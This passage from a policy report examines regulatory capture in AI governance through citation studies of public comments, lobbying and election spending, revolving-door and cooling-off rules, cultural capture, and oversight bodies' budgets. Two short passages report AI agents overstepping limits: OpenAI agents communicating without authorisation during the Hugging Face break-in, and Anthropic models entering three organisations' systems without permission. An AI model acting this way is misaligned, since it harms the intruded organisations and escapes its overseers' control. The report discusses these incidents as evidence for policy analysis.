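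Frontier AI gets far more press coverage than most toxic air standards, and wealthy donors support groups that follow it. Those groups are unlikely to miss a fight over whether to license models, but they could more easily miss a change to a testing standard deep in a technical annex. Wagner's theory is therefore most likely to apply to technical changes of that kind.

### What public comments on AI policy contain

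*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in comments sent to American federal agencies. The researchers chose 40 dockets, which are files of comments on a proposed rule or a request for information, from ten agencies. Every docket had led to some government response. The researchers removed very short comments, near-identical mass mailings and files they could not read, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments.

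The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations in each comment. They tested it on 101 documents they had labelled by hand, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 (1 is perfect) on a measure that penalises both missed and false citations. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare types of commenter at the same length:

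ln(expected citations) = 1.389 + b + 1.261 × L + organisation effect + docket effect

Here L is the logarithm of the comment's word count minus the average of that logarithm. The value of b depends on the type of commenter and is zero for businesses. The last two terms allow for organisations that always cite heavily and dockets that attract many citations. When L and the last two terms are zero, a business comment has e^1.389, or about 4.0, expected citations. For universities b is 0.876, so a comparable university comment has 2.4 times as many.

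| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | (baseline) | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

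The differences among the top four groups are not statistically significant. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Civil society organisations cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses did.

Companies' public comments contain less technical literature than those of every other kind of organisation. This counts against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with such material. But trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Firms may leave the formal arguments to their associations, in which case the figures for businesses alone understate how much evidence industry submits.

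Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, because earlier research had found this among food companies. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of 779 commenters, 55.8 per cent cited themselves at least once, but 38 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8 per cent). Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. An official who wants to know whose evidence dominates a docket should therefore look at individual organisations, including non-profit ones.

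When businesses cited their own research, about 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a subject for further study. They also write that businesses refer most often to their own research, but this does not match their data, in which businesses' own work made up 15.6 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities.

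The study is a weak test of Wagner's theory. Wagner is concerned with volume, and a regression that holds length constant removes much of its effect. The researchers also left out appendices, where a firm might put hundreds of pages of data. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there was often no final rule for a firm to challenge in court.

Citations are also a poor measure of what a firm knows. A developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model has no outside source to cite, yet its description may be the most valuable information in the docket. Businesses mostly cited websites. The researchers do not know what those websites contained, but some may have hosted companies' own technical reports.

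Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning groups that widen regulators' choices, because these organisations cite many kinds of source. But an organisation can cite laws, research and news articles in support of a single policy. The data do not include which policy each comment favoured, and the researchers accept that their measures are indirect.

The study has no data on private meetings or lobbying, which may matter more than public comments. It also cannot show whether any comment influenced a final rule. In a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which Tran and colleagues mention, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

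Their method suggests that software that finds citations for researchers could also help officials get through long filings. But they used models from Google and Anthropic, and an agency that used the same models would be relying on regulated firms' products to summarise arguments about how to regulate those firms. Firms can also use language models to write longer comments.

### Tests and documents written by developers

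Developers hold most of the key facts about AI safety, so they produce much of the evidence that an agency gets. Public comments seldom supply these facts.

European AI law relies on information from firms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information and give it to the authorities. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they write their own safety and security frameworks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires a developer to decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance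 that they are managed properly. The developer then describes these arrangements in its framework. An official can easily check that the framework covers all four responsibilities, but it is much harder to tell from a document whether the person in charge of a risk could stop a release.

Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of European AI regulation, in a study described in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. The companies help turn general duties into working methods of risk assessment, and they supply much of the infrastructure and expertise that AI depends on. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also sit on a task force, chaired by the EU AI Office, that supports the code's consistent application. The Commission replies that independent experts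 wrote the code, with input from nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society, universities and governments. Relying on companies makes capture easier, but it does not prove that capture has happened.

Bodies outside government face the same problem. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the United Nations panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about what AI can do. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. They do not think the panel has been captured, and it may have had little choice but to rely on developers, because so much of the evidence comes from them.

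An accurate report from a developer can still mislead a regulator. Suppose the regulator treats a model as dangerous if it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. The developer gives the model basic tools and one attempt at each task, and truthfully reports that it completed 30 per cent. With better tools and ten attempts at each task, the model would have completed 60 per cent. If the developer never ran the more thorough test, the regulator would not find the danger even if it obtained all the developer's records. An evaluator with access to the model could run that test, as could outside auditors if the developer lets them.

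Outside investigation can also reveal facts about a developer's conduct. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), discusses OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI admitted in the report that its agents had misbehaved in several ways, including by communicating without authorisation. According to the commentary, safety experts who investigated found that staff had noticed abnormal communications in tests as early as May but had let training continue. It also accuses OpenAI of avoiding questions about its safety culture.

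### What compulsion and direct access change

The European Commission first used its power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

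One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Compulsion matters most for these companies, because a regulator that relied on goodwill would have learned little from them.

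Compulsion also makes a false answer more expensive. According to Mondaq, each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. Mätzler notes that the first letters were less simple than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggests. The heading matters because under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, as distinct from the underlying models, companies don't have to answer a simple request, but those that do can still be fined for misleading the regulator.

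The EU's requests for information followed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission was in close contact with both companies about these incidents. The Commission's legal power over such cases is less certain, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. 虎嗅网 argues that this may exempt unreleased models from the duties to test for risks and report serious incidents, though the law is open to interpretation. If that reading is right, the AI Office would have no clear right to ask about a dangerous model still in testing, even though it could demand a full account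 of a less dangerous one already released.

Officials who demand information also get answers only to the questions they thought to ask. An agency that asks for "all safety evaluations" may receive thousands of pages, which recreates the problem Wagner described. A narrow question, such as how a model performed on one hacking test with and without its safeguards, is harder to evade, and the answer is quicker to check, but only someone who understands the test would know to ask it.

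Direct access to models lets officials find things the developer never wrote down. It also gives them more to hide, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. Suppose an agency that reads documents finds one hidden danger in five, while an agency that tests the models finds four in five. If officials in the second agency keep quiet about half of what they find, they still report two dangers in five, twice as many as the first agency would if it reported everything it found. Access is therefore worth having even with imperfect officials, but in this example it loses half its value if nobody outside the agency can see the results.

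If the agency published every result, a developer could not persuade it to hide one, but a detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon could help an attacker. The agency could instead publish its overall finding and send the full results to a second public body with the security clearance to read them. A developer that wanted to hide a result would then have to persuade both bodies, and the second would need staff who could understand the results.

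## Lobbying, jobs and shared outlook

A developer may influence officials' decisions even when it cannot control what they know. It can lobby them, and its owners can spend money to elect sympathetic legislators. Officials may also go easy on a firm because they hope to work there, or because they have come to see the technology as its staff do.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbyists meet legislators and officials, explain how a proposal would affect their clients, and often suggest different wording. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies also use dinners and panels for the same purpose. One said American lawmakers feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations can make a policy look like an industry-wide consensus, although larger members may have more control over what the association asks for. Many companies that support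 AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Companies that lobby the American federal government must report their spending every quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports from these filings that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $2.15 million from July to September 2026, while Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each amount was the company's highest for any quarter to date. Anthropic had spent $1.18 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more than the other three combined, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

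The three smaller figures add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the American watchdog group POGO, puts the same companies' total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it does not explain why the same three figures would add up to more. Spending is rising by either count.

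The wider lobbying industry is much larger. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

These figures measure effort and are weak evidence of what a company wanted or got. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company can list a subject in its filing without disclosing whether it supports or opposes a particular clause. OpenAI's subjects included oversight of model safety and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. On model safety, it could have been asking for stricter or weaker oversight. The amounts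 are also tiny for a company like Nvidia, which has a market value of about $6 trillion, so a small lobbying bill does not mean a company has little influence.

Much more money went into the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising if they do not coordinate it with a candidate. Two rival networks focused on AI. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of the races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

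| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

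Leading the Future's success rate is higher, at 85 per cent against 59 per cent, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 38 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win, its record in the other races would have been three wins out of ten. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and counted cryptocurrency and AI money together. The side backed by that money lost nine of the first twelve races called. The money behind the largest defeat, in Ohio, came from cryptocurrency groups, so her count does not isolate the effect of AI money.

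The clearest defeat for AI money was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate backed by AI super PACs. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, calls the race the super PACs' largest general-election bet. NDTV Profit puts their spending on Graham at more than $4.1 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, put it at $4.8 million and name the spender as Building the Future, a committee closely linked to Leading the Future.

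Public First, on the other side, also backed a losing candidate. It spent almost twice as much supporting Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, as Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost his primary. His defeat also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped after many OpenAI employees objected.

The effect of the advertising is hard to judge from these results, because Democrats did well across the country and Graham might have lost by more without the money. Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the successful candidate for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

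Campaign money can affect legislators who never receive it, because they fear it will be used against them. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would back candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose others. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a threat weakens when the spending visibly fails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Jacquez's view fits Peltzman's model, in which a politician gives an industry less when voters care more about the issue.

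A group that wants no new law still has an advantage, because a bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. That is not accurate, because Public First has spent money in favor of regulation, but spending may well be more effective at blocking a law than at passing one.

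### Lobbying over European AI rules

The EU's register of lobbyists records each organisation's total spending but does not break it down by law, so there is no reliable figure for lobbying on the AI Act alone. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports figures that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compiled from the register. The digital industry's declared spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The same groups give €73 million for technology in 2026, but La Notizia's *Lobby Ue, un 2026 da record* explains that this figure covers only the 23 largest technology spenders, so it does not show a fall.

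Meetings give a better idea of who got to speak to officials about AI. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings that high-level members of the European Commission held on AI in 2023 were with industry. The Commission later proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package loosening several digital laws, including the AI Act. La Notizia reports that 114 companies and nine civil society organisations took part in the preparatory consultations. Google had 22 meetings about the package, according to Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis.

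Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the package with technology companies' requests and claims to find their "fingerprints" on it. Such a match is weak evidence of influence, since European businesses also wanted lighter rules and the Commission had its own policy of simplification. Frequent meetings do not guarantee influence either. Since the 2024 European elections, the environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment have had 431 and 410 meetings with senior Commission officials and members of the European Parliament, compared with Google's 302, yet they have largely failed to stop the EU from weakening parts of its environmental agenda. Dagens PS notes that these groups mostly met Green and left-wing members, who are a minority, whereas American companies met members from across the political spectrum.

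Copied wording is stronger evidence. Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* mentions a claim by the journalists' cooperative Investigate Europe that the EU copied proposals from technology lobbyists into rules that let data centres keep their environmental impact secret. The EU denies it. If the texts match and the lobbyists' version came first, the industry wrote the clause, but proving capture would still require showing that the clause harms the public.

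Disclosure is the usual remedy for lobbying. The EU requires commissioners, senior officials and the legislators in charge of a bill to publish their meetings with lobbyists. But legislators may meet organisations that have not registered, and the Financial Times counted about 29,000 such meetings. The campaign groups also want a binding register with penalties for false entries. Their demand has some basis, because one of their complaints led nine groups to correct their declarations by almost €48 million in total.

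Most of the experts in the American interviews doubted that disclosure would be enough. Disclosure lets the public know that a meeting took place, but someone still has to read the record and have enough influence to respond. One interviewee wanted other groups to have more access before officials write a first draft, since later debate is mostly about changes to that draft. Limits on campaign spending also face an obstacle in the United States because courts treat independent political advertising as protected speech.

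### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between jobs in a regulator and jobs in the industry it regulates. Lobbying can influence an official from outside, but the prospect of a job at a firm gives the official a personal stake in pleasing it. An official who hopes to be hired may be lenient even if the firm has neither asked for leniency nor promised a job. Wanting to impress employers may also lead an official to work harder and enforce the rules more strictly.

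Two studies of American agencies reached opposite conclusions about whether the prospect of industry jobs makes officials more lenient. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied patent examiners at the Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests that the extra grants went to weaker inventions.

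The results fit the career motive better than a shared outlook. A firm might hire examiners who already share its idea of what deserves a patent, which would explain leniency towards the eventual employer. But this explains less well why leniency increased when firms were hiring, or why it extended to firms that never hired the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann call the results suggestive of capture.

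DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how aggressively the lawyers enforced the law by how much of investors' losses the agency recovered, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the agency named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more aggressive, which fits the idea that they were showing prospective employers their skill. But the study covers only cases that the agency took to court, so it would miss any favour a lawyer did a firm by dropping an investigation.

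The two results are compatible because the jobs offer different ways to impress a future employer. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs lawyers who can win difficult cases, and a government lawyer can show this ability by winning one. A patent examiner does less to show unusual skill by refusing a patent, while granting one pleases the applicant and its lawyers.

Testing AI models involves both searching for dangers and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An evaluator who finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack shows a skill that developers need for their own safety teams. A manager who judges the remaining risk is in a position more like a patent examiner's, because the developer wants a particular answer. An oversight body could therefore worry less about the future jobs of the people who search for dangers than about those of the people who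 sign the final judgement. There is no comparable study of AI evaluators yet. However, there are few large developers to work for, so an evaluator who offends one loses a larger share of the possible jobs than a lawyer who offends one law firm.

The examples from AI policy mostly concern lawmaking. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticised the technology industry. After co-founding the AI developer Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another expert mentioned a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Both cases show how a former official's contacts may help a company, but neither is evidence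 that the official favoured the company while in office.

In early 2024, some interviewees did not think this was a major problem yet. Others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, and one thought it could become as large as it is in the defence industry. Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few leading experts are both independent of the industry and uninterested in working in it after leaving government.

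Companies can also pay for people to work in government, and some technical advisers in Congress have had industry funding. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could reflect industry influence or just better judgement. Telling the two apart would require comparing industry-funded advisers with equally skilled advisers who have other funding.

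### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts what officials may do for some time after they leave office. Some restrictions cover only contact with the government. Under American federal law, senior officials may not lobby their former agency for a year, and officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case they handled. They may still take a job with a firm they regulated and advise it in private. Other restrictions cover the job itself. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

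A ban on lobbying protects an agency from being lobbied by its former staff. It does little to stop a tester from favouring a developer in the hope of joining its research team, because a research job involves no contact with the agency. Banning staff from taking such jobs addresses the motive more directly, but makes it harder for the agency to recruit.

Suppose an engineer can earn $600,000 a year at a developer and $200,000 at a government testing centre or a university. Working at the centre for two years costs her $800,000 in lost pay. If she has tested every developer and must wait a year before joining any of them, and she spends that year at a university, the cost rises to $1.2 million. The waiting period makes the centre's job 50 per cent more expensive for her, even if she never intended to favour any developer.

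The same ban has a smaller effect on the temptation to please developers. Over the five years after she leaves, a job at a developer would pay her $2 million more than one at a university. A one-year wait reduces that to $1.6 million, which leaves 80 per cent of the reward. A three-year wait would reduce it to $800,000 but would raise the total cost to her of two years of public service to $2 million. A stricter ban therefore protects the centre better only if people still apply to work there.

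A ban is most likely to deter the engineers with the best offers from developers, who are often the ones the centre most needs. It has little effect on people who never want to work for a developer. Some of these are excellent researchers, but a centre that can recruit only them has fewer candidates to choose from. A ban could also weaken the useful motive that deHaan and colleagues found, since an evaluator who cannot soon take a job in the industry has less reason to show it her skill.

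The centre could pay people while they wait. In the example, covering the engineer's lost pay would cost $400,000 on top of what she earned at the university, or $4 million a year if ten such people left, which is expensive for a small agency. Cheaper measures include assigning evaluators at random, having two people sign each judgement, and removing staff from a case once they start talking to a developer about a job. The last measure leaves a gap, because the patent examiners were lenient towards firms that never hired them.

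Wei and colleagues recommend stronger and better-enforced limits on later employment, but warn that governments also need technical talent and knowledge of what industry is doing. One of their interviewees said government ethics offices often do not know the AI industry well enough to spot a conflict of interest. An ethics officer who has never heard of a small evaluation company may not realise a large developer is its main customer. Training for those officers would improve enforcement without putting off recruits.

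### Cultural capture

An official who wants no job and takes no money can still come to favour the industry. James Kwak, a legal scholar, calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of the book that Carpenter and Moss edited. He describes three routes by which it can happen:

- **Identity.** People are more receptive to those they regard as members of their own group. A financial regulator who thinks of himself as a sophisticated market professional may find a banker's argument more natural than a consumer advocate's.
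- **Relationships.** People give more weight to those they know and will meet again. An official may soften a criticism to avoid an unpleasant conversation with a friend.
- **Status.** People tend to defer to those they see as more successful or more intelligent. If bankers seem brilliant, an official who doesn't understand a new financial product may assume that its inventors do.

Status was the most common of the three in the AI interviews, raised by seven interviewees. One expert said that some politicians like to be associated with "the cool tech CEO". Another described company executives who dismiss critics from outside the industry as out of date and claim that the people who build AI are not afraid of it. But many people who build AI are afraid of it, including some heads of the largest companies. Officials can defer to their warnings too, so admiration for developers could make an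 official too strict as well as too lenient.

Relationships also mattered, particularly to professional lobbyists. One interviewee described an executive whose personal connections gave them more of a voice in many debates. Auditors may be affected too, since they often attend the same conferences as the companies they assess. The evidence that identity mattered was weaker. Lobbyists appealed to party loyalty in the United States and to national pride in Europe, but no interviewee thought that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak believes they did with finance.

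That may change as testing bodies grow. Evaluators at a government centre and at a developer may have studied together, use the same methods and worry about the same risks. This makes it easier for them to share information about a dangerous model. It may also lead the government evaluators to accept a former colleague's assurance without the checks they would have made if it had come from a stranger.

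Cultural capture is hard to prove because other causes lead to the same behaviour. An official who agrees with a developer may have been persuaded by good evidence, have always believed in light regulation, or want a job. Officials may not know their own reasons, so asking them whether friendship or admiration affected a decision is unlikely to reveal the cause.

An experiment could test whether officials defer to status. Researchers could plant the same serious error in every copy of a risk assessment, put a famous developer's name on half the copies and an unknown university's on the rest, and distribute them to officials at random. If 60 per cent of officials noticed the error in the university's version and only 40 per cent in the developer's, the famous name would have made them less careful. The test needs a planted error because officials may have good reason to trust the developer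 somewhat more, given how much it knows about its own model. The experiment would not show that deference had changed a real policy.

Cultural capture also does not clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. A developer that invites officials to private dinners to win their sympathy could meet it, but officials may also admire a company that has made no such effort.

Many of the interviewees thought targeted remedies for cultural capture would not work. Governments cannot forbid officials to admire people, and a body that kept its staff away from developers would lose useful information. Wei and colleagues mention hiring people from varied backgrounds, changing the culture of agencies, and making officials more aware of the problem. Varied hiring is probably the most promising, because a colleague who does not share the group's assumptions can question them, provided they understand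 enough to be taken seriously.

### Two studies of influence on AI policy

The interviews by Wei and colleagues cover all of these channels and several others. In January and February 2024, the researchers interviewed people from government, academia and civil society, most of whom worked in the United States, with a few in the EU and Britain. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry might influence policy, could add others, and then said which mattered most at the time. The researchers coded the transcripts and counted the interviews in which each channel was named.

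| Form of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influence over which questions officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Academic capture means influence over the researchers policymakers consult. Companies fund university laboratories and professorships, and they control much of the computing power needed to study large models. One expert explained that companies can make academics who already agree with them more prominent by supporting them, without having to change anyone's mind. Information overload, the problem Wagner described, came up in only one interview.

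The counts show how widely these experts shared a concern, and their examples show how influence can work, but neither measures how strong each form of influence was. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting do not make it more powerful than campaign donations, which four experts considered important at the time. Showing the experts a table of possible answers may also have prompted some of their responses. The sample was not random, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the companies had no chance to dispute the examples. However, critics of industry were free to call American AI policy captured, and most did not think it was.

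In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from earlier research and media reports. They applied it to 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted a pattern, or about two and a half per article.

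The two most common kinds of case were "narrative capture" and "elusion of law". Narrative capture consisted mainly of claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Elusion of law covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

This method shows which kinds of influence reach the news, and other researchers can apply the same list to other events. It cannot show how common those kinds are overall, because journalists write about conflict and the four events gave companies particular reason to speak up. A quiet meeting about a technical standard may matter more than a speech at a summit but never be reported.

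Many of the cases would also fall short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A company that calls a law red tape is making an argument, which may be right or wrong. Breaking copyright law does not change the law, though the company may hope that governments will later legalise what it did. The 249 cases are therefore better read as possible attempts at influence than as successes.

Both studies emphasize influence over how people think and talk about regulation. Their agreement carries some weight because one relied on experts and the other on news reports. But public arguments are also the easiest form of influence for experts and journalists to notice. Neither method would reliably detect a tester who softened a report in the hope of a job. Detecting that would require personnel records and test results of the kind that the patent and SEC studies used.

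## Why oversight bodies lack technical experts

Most bodies that oversee AI have few people who can check a tester's work. A tester can soften a report unnoticed only if nobody else in the organisation can check it, so this shortage of expertise makes information capture easier. It also leads to mistakes that no firm intended.

### What it takes to judge a model

An oversight body needs people who can design and run tests, enough computing power to run them, access to the model, and leaders who understand the results.

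To test whether a model could help someone break into a water company's network, an oversight body has to build a realistic copy of the network, give the model suitable tools and decide how many attempts it gets. If the model fails, a tester must read through what it did, because the test software may have crashed before the model reached the hard part. Many programmers could run a finished test, but telling a weak model from a broken test takes experience with recent models, which is easiest to get at a developer. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with this expertise could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

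The computing power for testing is expensive because one attempt at a difficult task can take a model hours. If an attempt costs $25, a set of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each costs $50,000. Repeating the set with the model's safeguards on and off, and with two sets of tools, raises the cost to $200,000. Testing ten models a year would cost $2 million, a fifth of what Congress gives CAISI. A developer may let testers use its model for free, but then the developer decides how large the test can be.

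Oversight bodies usually have only a short time to examine a new model. Under Trump's June executive order, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. If a thorough evaluation takes 600 person-days, a team of 29 could finish it in a month with 21 working days, but a team of 12 would complete only 42 per cent of it.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make access compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review period that the government could extend by another 30 days. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Even with the extension, the team of 12 would finish only 84 per cent of the work, so a shortage of testers could allow developers to release models before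 their reviews were complete. The bill reduces some of this risk by assigning the reviews to the National Security Agency, which has far more technical staff than CAISI.

Finding leaders with technical expertise is a separate difficulty. The EU AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked on telecoms policy but had no direct experience of AI safety. His knowledge of how the Commission works is useful because companies may challenge the office's orders in court, but he will probably depend on his staff to tell him when a developer's test was too easy.

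### Budgets and staff in 2026

CAISSI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which uses the centre's earlier name, gives a figure of about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that covers two years.

This difference explains most of the disagreement over how CAISSI's funding compares with UK AISI's. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much funding, while the Associated Press story about CAISSI's staff puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. UK AISI has put its own funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is close to both six times $15 million ($90 million) and eight times $10 million ($80 million), so both comparisons are roughly right but use different American figures.

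The gap has widened. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million for the British institute, meant to last until 2030. At its current £66 million a year, that sum would last about 18 months. They listed $10 million for the American institute, which then had around a dozen staff.

The EU AI Office employs more people, but most of them do not test models. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in a parliamentary reply that the office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36 people in late July, and tportal puts it at 37. A September New York Times article, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter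 #112* (Uuk, 2026), puts it at about 40.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. That would have roughly doubled the unit, but the September headcount was barely higher than the July counts, so the 38 may be the unit's existing staff. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people.

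| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | £66 million a year | €46.5 million to set up (2024 figure) |
| Staff | Around a dozen in 2024 | More than three times CAISSI's in 2026 | More than 140 in 2026, including 35 to just over 40 in the safety unit |
| Pay and contracts | Ordinary federal pay stops just under $200,000 | Up to about £145,000 for technical staff in 2025 advertisements | Fixed EU pay grades, with many staff on temporary contracts |

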